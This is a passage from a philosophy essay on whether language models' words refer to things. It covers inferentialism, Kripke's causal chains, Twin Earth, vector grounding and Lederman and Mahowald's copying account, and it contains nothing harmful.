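The chemist's report identifies which liquid the woman was talking about only if the chemist's own word "H₂O" refers to a liquid. Someone else could report on what the chemist is talking about, but the words in that report would need referents too. Adding interpreters doesn't answer the permutation argument, because we can reshuffle the referents of everybody's words at once. If we reassign both the speaker's phrase "the melon" and the reporter's phrase "the melon" to the apple, the report "She claims of the melon that it is heavy" is as accurate as before.

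Brandom has a good reply to part of this. A chemist who uses the word "H₂O" in a report is talking about H₂O, and she doesn't first have to prove that the word refers. To prove it, she would have to step outside language and compare her words with the world. Brandom also rejects the idea that linguistic practices are separate from the world of things. In a passage Forrai quotes, he calls these practices "solid" because they involve the actual things people deal with.

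The reply explains what people are doing when they say what someone refers to, but not what makes such a statement correct. When the two chemists disagree about the diary, Brandom can say that each judges from a perspective and takes the other to be wrong. That is true, but one of them has misread the diary, and we would like to know what makes that reading wrong. If the answer is that the writer's practice involved H₂O, then contact with the liquid helps determine the referent. If the only answer is what each interpreter would say, then the same is true of the word "water" in a chatbot's output or a person's speech.

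### Inference, substitution and pronouns in models

Arai and Tsugawa argue that Brandom's theory suits language models well. Sellars and Brandom think that "This is an apple, so it's a fruit" is a good inference even without the premise that all apples are fruits. Models learn inferences like this from examples of how people use the words, and nobody has to program in the rules of logic.

Arai and Tsugawa also find something like anaphora. In the sentence "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", the attention mechanism of BERT, an early language model, links "it" strongly to "that" and "pig". Substitution fits language models less well. Brandom identifies names by checking which swaps preserve good inferences in both directions, as with "the morning star" and "the evening star", and nobody designs models to sort words this way.

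The link between "it" and "pig" ensures only that "it" refers to whatever "pig" refers to. A chain of pronouns can pass a referent along, but the first word in the chain must get its referent some other way. It may help if that word comes from a person. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Is the water in my kettle still hot?" and it replies, "It should be, if you boiled it a few minutes ago." The user will naturally take "it" to mean the water in their kettle. On Twin Earth, that liquid is XYZ, even if the model learned only from text written on Earth. So Brandom's theory can explain how a model's pronoun might get its referent from the user's question. It is less clear what to say about the word "water" when the model brings up the subject itself.

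Brandom distinguishes *hyper-inferentialism*, on which only inferences between sentences count toward meaning, from his own *strong inferentialism*, which also counts the circumstances in which it is correct to apply a word, such as seeing something red. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that text-only models fit the first view but not the second, while models that also process images could fit the second. They focus on text-only models and conclude that these don't represent the world at all.

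One of their reasons is that if we replaced every "Apples are red" in the training texts with "Apples are rainbow-coloured", the model would probably come to "believe" the new sentence. This shows that the model depends on people for its information, but its sentences could still be about apples. A reader who has never been to Peru also depends on what others write. If a guidebook writer lies about Peru, the reader's resulting false beliefs are still about Peru.

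Arai and Tsugawa also propose that truth, for a chatbot, depends on agreement between the chatbot and the people who talk to it and rate its answers. They take Brandom to hold a theory of this kind. On such a theory, "Apples are rainbow-coloured" would be true if all the raters approved of it. Brandom can avoid this result because, in his essay, calling a claim true means endorsing it, not reporting that other people do. One person who has seen an apple can therefore consistently say that everyone else is wrong.

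### Can a model be committed to a claim?

This account assumes that the speaker can take on commitments. A recent article, *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, argues that language models can't. Sambrotta (2026) presents and extends its case in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*. The article relies on the difference between following a rule and merely behaving in line with one. A river may keep to the left of a road for miles without following any rule to do so. Children learn to follow rules for words because adults correct them, and in correcting them, adults treat them as answerable for what they said. Training, by contrast, fits a model to statistical patterns. The article holds that human feedback doesn't change this, and that chatbots therefore only simulate assertion.

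Arai and Tsugawa describe the same feedback as a kind of sanction, and therefore as a way of bringing a model under rules. The article seems more convincing on this point, because a worker who ranks two answers is choosing the better sample, not challenging anyone to defend a claim.

But people do challenge chatbots. They ask for reasons, point out contradictions and stop relying on answers that the chatbot can't support. If commitments exist because people treat one another as committed, this seems to be a start towards chatbots having them. A sceptic can point out that people also stop relying on a broken thermometer, which was never committed to anything, but nobody asks a thermometer for reasons, and it couldn't give any.

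The article also argues that, when a chatbot is used in typical ways, no one else is committed to what it writes, because it doesn't speak on behalf of any identifiable person or organisation. That seems right for a general chatbot explaining a poem, but not for a shop's chatbot that tells customers they have thirty days to return a kettle, since customers can reasonably hold the shop to that.

Another suggestion is that models resemble young children, who are only partly able to make assertions. The article replies that children already have some sensitivity to what follows from what, whereas models respond only to which words tend to occur together. This reply moves too quickly from how a model is trained to what it can do. A model might predict words well partly because it has become sensitive to what follows from what, and there is some evidence that models learn entailments from text.

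Sambrotta proposes the term "degenerate speech acts" for sentences that have the form of assertions when no speaker can bear the commitment. He grants that chatbots give reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims, but he thinks no amount of such behaviour is enough for commitment. He also allows that future systems might have commitments. If behaviour can't show that they do, it is hard to see what evidence could.

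Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, reports a very small test. In November 2025, he asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model replied that such companions can provide "genuine comfort" and that regulation was better than a ban. When Muhammad asked it to reconsider the question in harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting", it kept its conclusion but called for stronger regulation. He then told it to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions made people more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. The model agreed that this conflicted with what it had said and that a ban would become "more defensible". But it never plainly took back the claim about comfort, and it mostly discussed the findings as something that might turn out to be true.

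Muhammad concludes that the model could describe how a view should be revised but didn't clearly revise its own. This is weak evidence even about that model, because he had made up the studies and the model could reasonably treat them as hypothetical, as a careful person might have. He concedes that the test is narrow and the standard is strict, since people often change their minds without acknowledging it. Even a plain retraction wouldn't have satisfied Sambrotta.

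A more awkward problem is who or what would hold the commitment. Suppose a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations tells one user that a bridge is open, admits its mistake when the user objects, and a minute later tells another user that the bridge is open. If the commitment belongs to the model, the model has withdrawn it and taken it on again for no reason. If it belongs to the single conversation, the model did nothing inconsistent, but then each speaker exists only as long as a chat lasts. Muhammad didn't have to settle this, because the test covered three prompts in one conversation.

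Brandom distinguishes *sentience*, the awareness that a cat has when it is awake, from *sapience*, the ability to act and think for reasons. In discussing the proposal that a system could be sapient without being sentient, Sambrotta cites Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026), which takes an inferentialist approach to language models. Sambrotta answers that models lack awareness and can't have commitments either. So even if Simonelli is right to separate sapience from sentience, someone would still have to show that models can be answerable for what they write.

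In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton takes a position between the two sides. When a model writes "The capital of France is Paris", people can infer that Paris is in France and rule out Lyon as the capital, and the model can adjust its answers when someone corrects it. Leighton thinks this makes models participants in linguistic practice. But he denies that they are responsible for their claims, because they don't treat those claims as their own commitments.

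### Reference without membership

If a model can't have commitments, then strictly speaking we can't report that it claims of H₂O that it boils at 100 degrees, because it claims nothing. Its sentence is still a sentence of English, like the one the monkey typed, and a reader who accepts it takes on a commitment. "Water" then refers to whatever it refers to when the reader uses it. So the same answer from the same model would be about H₂O for a reader on Earth and about XYZ for a reader on Twin Earth.

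An encyclopedia taken to Twin Earth differs from a language model's output because the encyclopedia's writers asserted what they wrote. Many people also asserted the sentences the model learned from, but perhaps none of them wrote the sentence the model has just produced. Brandom's theory doesn't explain how their commitments could carry over to a new sentence that none of them endorsed.

Leighton points out that maps and diagrams can be right or wrong even though they have no intentions, and he suggests that a model's outputs get their content in a similar way, from how people use and correct them. The comparison makes it easier to accept that the outputs have content without a speaker who is responsible for them. But people on twin planets, each with its own Paris, could use and correct identical maps in the same way, and the maps would still show different cities.

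If models can instead be committed to claims, an interpreter could report what a model is talking about, as the chemists did with the women of 1750. Twin models would give the same reasons and withdraw the same claims, so to choose between "H₂O" and "XYZ" the interpreter would need to know from whom each model had taken over the word "water".

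## Reference through the causal history of words

One twin model learned the word "water" from texts by people on Earth, who drank H₂O, and the other learned it from texts by people on Twin Earth, who drank XYZ. According to causal theories of reference, words with different origins can refer to different things, even if nobody who uses the words knows that their origins differ.

### How a name travels

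Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures from 1970, describes how names refer through their causal history. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, other people meet him, and the name spreads from person to person. Eventually a woman overhears the name "Richard Feynman" in a marketplace. She knows that Feynman is a famous physicist, but she couldn't say how he differs from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist, and she has forgotten who mentioned him. She still refers to Feynman when she uses the name, because a *causal chain* of uses connects her with him.

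The chain begins with a naming, which Kripke calls a baptism. The person who gives the name usually points at the thing, but can also describe it. The astronomer Leverrier could have named Neptune before anyone had seen it by describing it as the planet that was disturbing the orbits of certain others. Later users of the name don't need to know the description.

Kripke argued against the view that a name refers to whoever best fits what the speaker believes. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved arithmetic to be incomplete. Suppose an unknown man called Schmidt really found the proof, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Schmidt would then best fit what these people believe, so on this view they would be referring to him when they say "Gödel". But it seems that they have been talking about Gödel all along and have a false belief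 about him.

This problem for role theories differs from the one that twins raise, because a word's role fits both twins equally well, whereas here the role fits the wrong man better. A role theorist could add "the person from whom I ultimately have the name" to the role, but people can be mistaken about that too. In another of Kripke's examples, a man picked up "Cicero" from people who used it for the Roman orator, but later thinks he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Kripke holds that the man refers to the orator, because reference depends on the chain through which the name actually reached him. This makes the account easier to apply to language models, which usually can't report which text they learned a name from.

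### Luke, the ants and Izzy

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this picture to models through the example of a logic student called Luke. Luke first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano in a one-sentence article, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. He texts this to a friend. His claim is false, since Gödel found the proof, but it is still about Peano, even though the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead and Luke couldn't tell the two men apart. The name he writes refers to Peano because the article connected him with a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

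In a case that Mandelkern and Linzen adapt from Putnam, the friend is at a picnic and sees ants leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the same sentence. The trail is not about Peano, because no history connects its shape to him.

If a model learns from the article that Luke read and then produces the sentence, is it more like Luke or like the ants? Bender and Koller would say that the model received only form. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that it received forms with histories, and that a history can settle what a word refers to even for someone who has no access to it, as it does for Luke. So they think the important question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They don't claim to have proved that it does, but they note that chatbots, unlike ants, use language with people in ordinary ways.

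They also describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and turns his brainwaves into messages. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Although Izzy has only ever seen text, most people would probably say that he had joined their speech community and was talking about Peano.

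The case of Izzy is a good reply to the claim that isolation from the world prevents reference. It is less helpful on whether models can refer, because Izzy is a person who presumably wants to get out and wants the people at the other end to understand him. If a model has no such wants, a critic can say that this is why its words don't refer.

### One set of weights, two histories

If models can join these chains, the twins' words have different referents. The model trained on Earth's texts uses "water" to refer to H₂O, because that is the liquid in the word's history on Earth, while its twin uses it to refer to XYZ. "Paris" would refer to a different city in each model's outputs even if the two planets were exactly alike.

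Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* explains more fully how a model could join a chain, and makes the task harder by assuming that models have no mental states. The people who wrote the training texts were links in the chains for the names they used. Training on those texts builds a model that uses words as the writers did, and Koch argues that this passes the referents on. A model can't name anything by pointing at it, but it doesn't need to if it takes over names people have already given.

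Koch extends the argument from names to words for kinds. If "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the local samples, as Putnam also thought, then each model inherits a word for a different liquid. Koch thinks the same holds for many words outside science, such as "money", because people can also introduce them through examples.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think that Kripke's account needs changing before it can apply to AI, and they build on a rival version by the philosopher Gareth Evans. In one of Evans's examples, a boy nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and a few old villagers mistake him for the boy. Younger villagers pick up the name from them and intend to use it as they do, and the chain leads back to the boy. But once the old villagers have died, it is more natural to say that "Turnip"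 refers to the hermit.

Evans's solution was to look at where the speakers' information comes from. If the younger villagers believe that Turnip lives over the hill and hates visitors, they believe it because of the hermit. He is the *dominant causal source* of what they associate with the name, so the name refers to him, even if some of those beliefs are false.

Evans had people's beliefs in mind. Cappelen and Dever extend his account, proposing that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Koch suggests that for a text-only model, this information could be data about which words tend to occur near a name. For example, water freezes, someone sees it and writes "The water froze", and training on this sentence slightly changes the model's weights. In the other twin, the same change traces back to XYZ rather than water.

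On all these accounts, nobody could tell what a model's words refer to by examining the model. If engineers mixed up the twins on two unlabelled drives, no test of the weights or outputs would show which model's "water" referred to which liquid. Some people will find that hard to accept, but a perfect forgery of a banknote also differs from a genuine note only in where it came from.

### Why water and not oxygen?

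Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that history explains much less than it seems to. He starts from the idea that when we ask why something happened, we usually want to know why it happened *rather than* something else. Suppose John has paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis, and his friends José and Maryan don't. We can explain why John got it and they didn't by saying that only he had untreated syphilis, even though most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis. The explanation works because it mentions something that was present in John's case and absent from the others.

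The causal history of "water" explains well why the word refers to H₂O on Earth rather than to XYZ, since H₂O was present when people learned and used the word and XYZ was not. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen. Every molecule of H₂O contains an oxygen atom, so whenever someone on Earth pointed at water and named it, oxygen was there too. The causal chain from today's uses of the word therefore leads back to both.

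Ostertag considers several repairs. Going back to the original naming doesn't help, because oxygen was present then too. Nor can the whole community defer to itself. Another repair has ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who supposedly use "water" only for pure H₂O. But chemists also ask for a glass of water, which is never pure, and their use of the word varies even at work. They will accept the usual mixture of isotopes for a warm water bath, but may need something more precise for a sensitive experiment. This repair would have to explain how other speakers defer to only the right uses, and Ostertag doubts that anyone could explain this without mentioning what speakers believe or intend.

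One might object that an explanation doesn't have to rule out every alternative. Ostertag replies that once everyone knows that oxygen is also in the causal history of "water", mentioning that history no longer explains why the word refers to H₂O. This reply seems fair, because a determination rule has to yield a referent, and a rule that yields both a liquid and one of its ingredients doesn't determine which of them the word refers to.

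The inferential role of "water" could supply what is missing. People infer from "It's water" that it will put out the fire, that they can drink it, and that it freezes on a cold night. The first inference would fail if "water" referred to oxygen, because oxygen makes fires burn faster.

| Candidate | In the history of "water" on Earth? | Fits the role of "water"? |
|---|---|---|
| H₂O | Yes | Yes |
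| Oxygen | Yes | No |
| XYZ | No | Yes |

The causal history of the word "water" leaves H₂O and oxygen as candidates for what it refers to, while its inferential role leaves H₂O and XYZ. Only H₂O fits both. If this is right, inferential role is necessary for reference but not sufficient.

Causal history makes it much harder to reshuffle the referents of many words at once. This matters because the role of "water" can exclude oxygen only if "fire" and "drink" already have referents, and a critic could propose reshuffling those along with the referent of "water". If every object in the world is a candidate for every word, almost any pattern of sentences fits in countless ways. There are far fewer options if the candidates for "melon" are only the things that helped cause people's use of the word, such as melons, their skins and their seeds. A sceptic might suggest reinterpreting "helped cause"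 as well, but Lewis's reply about natural kinds also applies to causal histories.

It is less clear *whose* inferences narrow down the referent. The woman in the market place knows almost nothing about Feynman, and Luke knows even less about Peano. On Koch's account, the phrase "same liquid" comes from the way people introduced and explained "water", and it already excludes oxygen, which is a gas at room temperature. Speakers who join the chain later can inherit a referent that others have already narrowed down. So the inferential role may be necessary somewhere in the community but not in every speaker. In that case, a model's "water" could refer to H₂O because of inferences made by the people who wrote its training text, even if the model made hardly any.

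*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) still gives a reason to care about the model's own inferences. It warns that reference seems too thin if it is only a link from a model's output back to an object, because the link doesn't explain how the inherited referent comes to guide what the model does. A program that could only print the word "water" might inherit the right history, but it couldn't tell someone whose sleeve is on fire what to do. This point concerns what makes reference useful, though, not which liquid the word refers to.

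### Does a borrower have to intend anything?

For Kripke, someone who receives a name through a causal chain must also intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention. Their use of the name is causally connected to the emperor, but it refers to the aardvark.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on this condition. They accept that speakers can refer to things they know nothing about, but only if those speakers intend to defer to others, and they think models have no such intention. The intention can be implicit. In their version of Luke's story, Lucy reads about Peano on a web page and acquires a concept that later leads her to say "Peano". If she then gave the name to an aardvark, she would need a second concept to explain her new use of it.

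Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that models lack even this much. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish, so they argue that it cannot register that its vectors stand for words. Since training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, any intention it had would be an intention to predict tokens. A model also samples its tokens partly at random. Sita, by contrast, may choose between several wordings when someone asks her the way from Jackson Heights to NYU, but all of them express what she believes about the route.

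The point about fish isn't persuasive. Nerve cells handle sights, smells and balance as well as language, and nobody concludes from this that people can't tell which of their thoughts are about words. The answer depends on what a particular network has learned. The point about prediction assumes that a system can't acquire other aims while learning to predict, which is what the two sides disagree about.

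Randomness affects only which name a model produces, not whom the name stands for. Suppose a model is completing "The incompleteness of arithmetic was proved by" and gives "Gödel" a probability of 0.9 and "Peano" 0.1. If a random draw produces "Peano", it would be odd to say the model intended to name Peano rather than Gödel. But the model can still meet Kripke's condition, which requires the speaker to use "Peano" for whoever others use it for.

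There is also some evidence that models can do what Lucy does with her two concepts. If a user writes that Napoleon is an aardvark and asks what to feed him, a chatbot will suggest termites rather than a meal for an emperor. If a user asks about Waterloo in another conversation, it will write about the emperor. Something inside the model must differ between the two cases to produce different answers. That difference may or may not be an intention, but it plays part of the role that Hattiangadi and Schoubye assign to implicit intentions.

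Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a thick version of the requirement from a thin one. On the thick version, speakers refer to whatever fits the beliefs they intend to express. Luke's case shows that this is wrong, since he would then be referring to Gödel. On the thin version, speakers need only intend to use the word for whatever its history in their community makes it stand for. Even this is too demanding if they have to think about communities and reference, because small children refer to things without doing so. A child might still have the intention implicitly. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could, since intentions may require consciousness, goals of one's own or something else that models lack. They warn only against holding models to a standard that children don't meet.

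Koch instead asks *when* a speaker needs the intention. People usually say "Obama" without any thought of conforming to other people's use, so they can't need the intention every time. After someone has learned a name, Koch argues, it keeps its referent unless they decide to use it differently, as Kripke does with the aardvark. But when they first learn the name, something has to connect their use with earlier uses, and in people this may well be an intention. Koch thinks training makes this connection for a model, because it makes the model use each word as its training texts do.

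This is the best reply to the argument from missing intentions, because it explains what Kripke's condition is for. But it is not enough for a model to use words as the texts do. The Earth model uses "water" exactly as the writers on Twin Earth do, though it didn't get the word from them. So it must also matter that the Earth texts produced the model's use, which leaves open what sort of production counts, perhaps copying or design. Ostertag agrees that nothing in principle stops models' words from referring if models have the right intentions or if reference doesn't require deference, but he doubts that either is the case.

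### Names that many people share

Most names belong to more than one person. Kripke suggests treating a shared name as several names that sound the same, so that the philosopher's name "Aristotle" is one name and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis's is another. This is easy to apply when a speaker has one of the men in mind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model can't easily refer through the causal history of its words. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model stores one vector for the name. Either no single person is the dominant source of that vector, or perhaps the boxer Muhammad Ali is. In the second case, they say, when a bank's chatbot tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score, its "Muhammad" will refer to the boxer.

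This would be a serious problem if a name's referent depended only on its stored vector. But the bank's chatbot has just received the name from the customer or his file. Koch allows that a chatbot can borrow a name from a user's message, although the borrowed referent lasts only as long as the chat. The chain then runs through the customer's file to the customer, and the boxer isn't part of it. Cappelen and Dever could similarly say that the relevant information is what the chatbot is using in this conversation, including an address and an income, and that the customer is its main source.

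Sometimes a name has a causal history but no referent. In another of Kripke's examples, a teacher tells pupils about an invented mathematician who squared the circle, which is impossible. The teacher calls him "George Smith", the first name that comes to mind, which is also the name of the teacher's neighbour. Kripke doubts that the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour, although a causal chain leads back to him. Similarly, a model asked for a detective story may well call the detective George Smith. The name appears in the training texts partly because of thousands of real George Smiths, but the story isn't about any of them.

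With people, we explain this by saying that the teacher didn't intend to pass on the neighbour's name. If models have no intentions, a causal theorist needs another way to distinguish inventing a George Smith from reporting on one. In this case, the theorist can point to the request for a story. It is harder when a model makes up an expert called George Smith in answer to a factual question, because the answer could be a false claim about a real George Smith or a claim about nobody. If nothing in the conversation or the training texts connects the answer with one George Smith more than another, it is probably about nobody.

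### A model trained on both planets' texts

Suppose engineers collect equal amounts of text from Earth and Twin Earth, written before chemists on either planet knew what their liquid was made of, and train one model on all of it. As in the small example of twin models, each planet's text could consist of the same four sentences, such as "Rain is water" and "Water is wet". In the combined collection, "water" ends a sentence six times and comes before "is" twice. After "water", the simple model therefore gives a probability of 6/8, or 3/4, to stopping and 1/4 to "is". This makes it identical to each twin model, though it has two liquids in its history. Retraining it without the Earth texts would produce the same model, and so would retraining it without the Twin Earth texts. So we can't find out which liquid is responsible for the model's use of "water" by asking what would have happened without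 one of them.

On Kripke's picture, the writers used two words that looked the same, each with its own causal chain. The model's word continues both chains, and nothing about the chains favours one over the other. Mandelkern and Linzen can say that the model belongs to two speech communities and that its "water" is indeterminate between H₂O and XYZ. This indeterminacy causes trouble only for sentences that are true of one liquid and false of the other. "Water quenches thirst" is true whichever liquid the word refers to, so we can call it true. But if the model guesses "Water contains hydrogen" and XYZ contains none, the guess is true on one reading and false on the other, and we may be unable to say more than that.

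Koch's account doesn't settle the matter either. Training passes on the referents that words have in the texts, and in these texts the word has two, H₂O and XYZ. The word might apply to anything that is the same liquid as one of the samples, and so to both, much as "jade" covers two minerals. But none of the writers used it that way.

For Cappelen and Dever, what "water" refers to depends on which source is dominant. They allow dominance to depend partly on the interests of the people who interpret the system, not only on the quantity of text. If only quantity mattered, neither source would be dominant when the amounts were equal, and one more page from Earth would make "water" refer to H₂O, which is hard to believe. If interests matter too, H₂O might be dominant for a reader on Earth and XYZ for a reader on Twin Earth. The word then has a definite referent for each reader, but the drawback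 is that readers help decide what it refers to.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the mixed model's word refers to nothing, as they would say of the other two models' words. But even the right intention wouldn't help the mixed model. If half of Izzy's messages came from Earth and half from Twin Earth, and he had no idea there were two planets, he would sincerely intend to use "water" as everyone else does, but the people on each planet would be using it for a different liquid. Zoologists were in a similar position with the common pipistrelle before they found that they had been calling two species of bat by one name.

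In a conversation, the mixed model's use of "water" can have a definite referent, because a reply can take its referent from the user's question, as in the kettle example. When the model introduces the word itself, more training could favor one referent. The engineers might add the same four Earth sentences repeatedly, until 99% of the text came from Earth. It would then be reasonable to say that "water" referred to H₂O. But the proportions would still be 3/4 and 1/4, so the model would not have changed.

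## Reference through training, function or copying

A model trained on Earth's texts got the word "water" from people who drank H₂O. That history might give the word its referent in more than one way. Training might select some of the model's inner states because they keep track of water, much as evolution selected hearts because they pump blood. Or the model might copy the word, as a photocopier does, and the copy might keep the original's referent. Neither obviously requires the model to intend anything.

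### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where looking up one string of characters leads only to more strings. This is the *symbol grounding problem*. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise a similar problem for language models. They ask how a vector could refer to something in the world without depending on people's interpretations. They separate five things that writers call "grounding", which differ in what they connect a word such as "dog" with:

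| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Inner images, sounds or movements, such as the look of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation understands by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored information, such as a database of facts about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect one representation with another. An inner image of a dog also needs something to make it about dogs. Relational grounding is close to what a narrow role provides, and they allow that it may be enough for words like "and".

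The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about a thing through a causal link, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The causal link isn't enough, because smoke carries information about fire but can't be wrong about it. Some cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to edges, and certain drawings make them respond where there is no edge. That counts as an error because evolution selected those cells for detecting edges.

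A text-only model has causal links to the world through the people who wrote its training texts. It is harder to show that training gives the model's states the function needed for reference, since the model's immediate task is only to predict tokens.

### What feedback selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is about tuning on human preferences. Suppose someone asks a model at what temperature water boils on top of Mount Everest. The model gives "100 degrees" a probability of 0.6 and "about 70 degrees" 0.4. Judges who care only about accuracy prefer the second answer, and tuning raises its probability to 0.9. Tuning could do this by strengthening a state that links altitude with boiling points, which would also improve the model's answers about other mountains. That state persists because it helps produce answers that fit how water behaves, so its function is to carry information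 about water, even if the model still makes mistakes.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that tuning is a fairly marginal procedure. Models are already impressive without it, so it would be odd if tuning were what made their states about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system can be impressive without having such states, and that many simple animals that aren't impressive do have them. That is a good reply, since the edge-detecting cells have such states and aren't clever.

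The judges are a bigger problem, because they compare the answers with what they believe, and few of them have checked the boiling point of water at high altitude. If they all believed that water boils at 100 degrees everywhere, tuning would favour that answer. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that theories of function became credible because of animals, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas a model's selection history is connected with the world through human raters.

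Borrowing doesn't rule out reference. A geography teacher who has never seen Everest can still mark a pupil's answers about it. But Cojocariu's point makes it less clear what tuning selects for. A state that tracks the boiling point of water and a state that tracks what judges believe about it would earn the same scores wherever the judges are right. A theory of reference has to determine whether the state is about the boiling point or the judges' beliefs, though Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers have worried too much about making content determinate.

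The problem is smaller when feedback depends on physical results rather than on anyone's beliefs. A robot that reaches for a glass either picks it up or doesn't. Even so, Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a body is enough. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model, so its states gain no new functions. Similarly, they doubt that CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, has the right kind of training. In a 2026 blog post, they contrast such systems with newer ones, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training selects inner states because they help the robot act successfully. They add that what a model's states track may not match human concepts at all.

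### Selection by predicting text

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that training a model to predict text can sometimes select for internal states that are about the world. People can describe one situation in a huge number of ways, so a model with limited capacity does better to track the situation than to memorise the descriptions.

Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its vectors that encoded whether each square was empty, "mine" or "yours". When they changed a square's encoding from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so the model uses its record of the board to predict moves.

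But the lists of moves would be the same if people played with painted stones or marked the squares on paper. The experiment shows that the model tracks the structure of the game, which does not by itself show that the model's states are about plastic discs. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to work only in limited areas, since few subjects have rules as strict as those of a board game.

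### Butlin's case for chatbots

Patrick Butlin's *Sharing our concepts with machines* (2021) starts from conversation. As Søgaard reports, Butlin holds that to understand a human language, a machine must have concepts that refer to the same things as some of its common words. Chatbots can acquire such concepts from the people they talk to if they meet three criteria:

- **Deference to experts.** If a chatbot learns that doctors don't count a pain in the thigh as arthritis, it must be disposed to stop counting it too.
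- **Apparent *de jure* coreference.** It must treat separate uses of a word as being about the same thing without needing an extra premise to connect them.
- **Covariation.** Its states must vary with what they are about.

Butlin thinks chatbots can meet the last criterion because they will rely heavily on what people tell them about particular parts of the world. Søgaard answers that models without this kind of conversation also meet all three criteria, if "experts" include the people who wrote the training texts. Conversation can make a chatbot more up to date, since a user can tell it that a bridge closed this morning. But this doesn't affect whether the chatbot's words refer, since even a castaway with last year's newspapers can talk about the bridge.

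### Words that already have a meaning

Grindrod argues that we should apply theories of how words get their meaning to language models, not theories of how mental states do. A speaker joins a language that already exists, so a model's words could be meaningful even if nothing in the model counts as a thought.

Grindrod applies two such theories. In Gareth Evans's account of naming practices, *producers* know the person named and keep the name tied to that person, while *consumers* pick up the name from others. Grindrod says a model can use names in this practice but can't be a producer. In Ruth Millikan's theory, a word's function is whatever explains why people keep reproducing it. People keep saying "water" because it helps them direct one another to water. When a model reproduces the word, its copy could have that function too, just as a newly copied key has the function of opening a particular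 door.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, also explains reference by starting with the language rather than the speaker. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing no Swahili except that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. "Mbwa" still refers to dogs, and what he has said may be true. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this kind of utterance a *phatic act*, which requires sensitivity to grammar but not an understanding of the words. By contrast, dust that happened to settle in the same shape would contain no words. Green concludes that language models' words keep their standard meanings, since the models are clearly sensitive to grammar.

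Green thinks this is better than Koch's appeal to causal chains because it also covers words such as "every" and "must", which don't stand for things. He adds that Koch overlooks the possibility that the intention Kripke requires of speakers is implicit. On Green's own account, a model needs no such intention. The title of Pepp's 2025 article, *Reference without intentions in large language models*, describes the same general position.

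Sensitivity to grammar distinguishes a model from dust but not from its twin, because the grammar is the same on both planets. To say that one model's "water" has the meaning that is standard on Earth, Green needs to explain why the word belongs to Earth's English, and the obvious reason is that the model got it from there.

### Photocopies and new sentences

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the idea that a model is a technology for passing on what people have written. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has *basic* reference, which by their definition only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The same word on a photocopy of the page has *derivative* reference. It refers to Shakespeare even if the page fell into a faulty copier by accident.

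Most of a model's sentences are new, however, so they are not copies of an original. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that copies single words at random. Each word may refer, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the result is a fluke and not a meaningful sentence. They then imagine a program that copies that sentence but replaces the name with another. "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is new and false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

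They argue that language models preserve something broader, *intelligibility*. Preserving grammar would not be enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would almost certainly produce gibberish. So a new sentence can inherit both its words' referents and its intelligibility from the training texts. This explains how people's commitments could matter to a sentence that none of them wrote. Like Kripke's chains, the account also gives the twins' words different referents.

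### A name for a crooked mast

Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for this view, the *novel reference problem*. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before.

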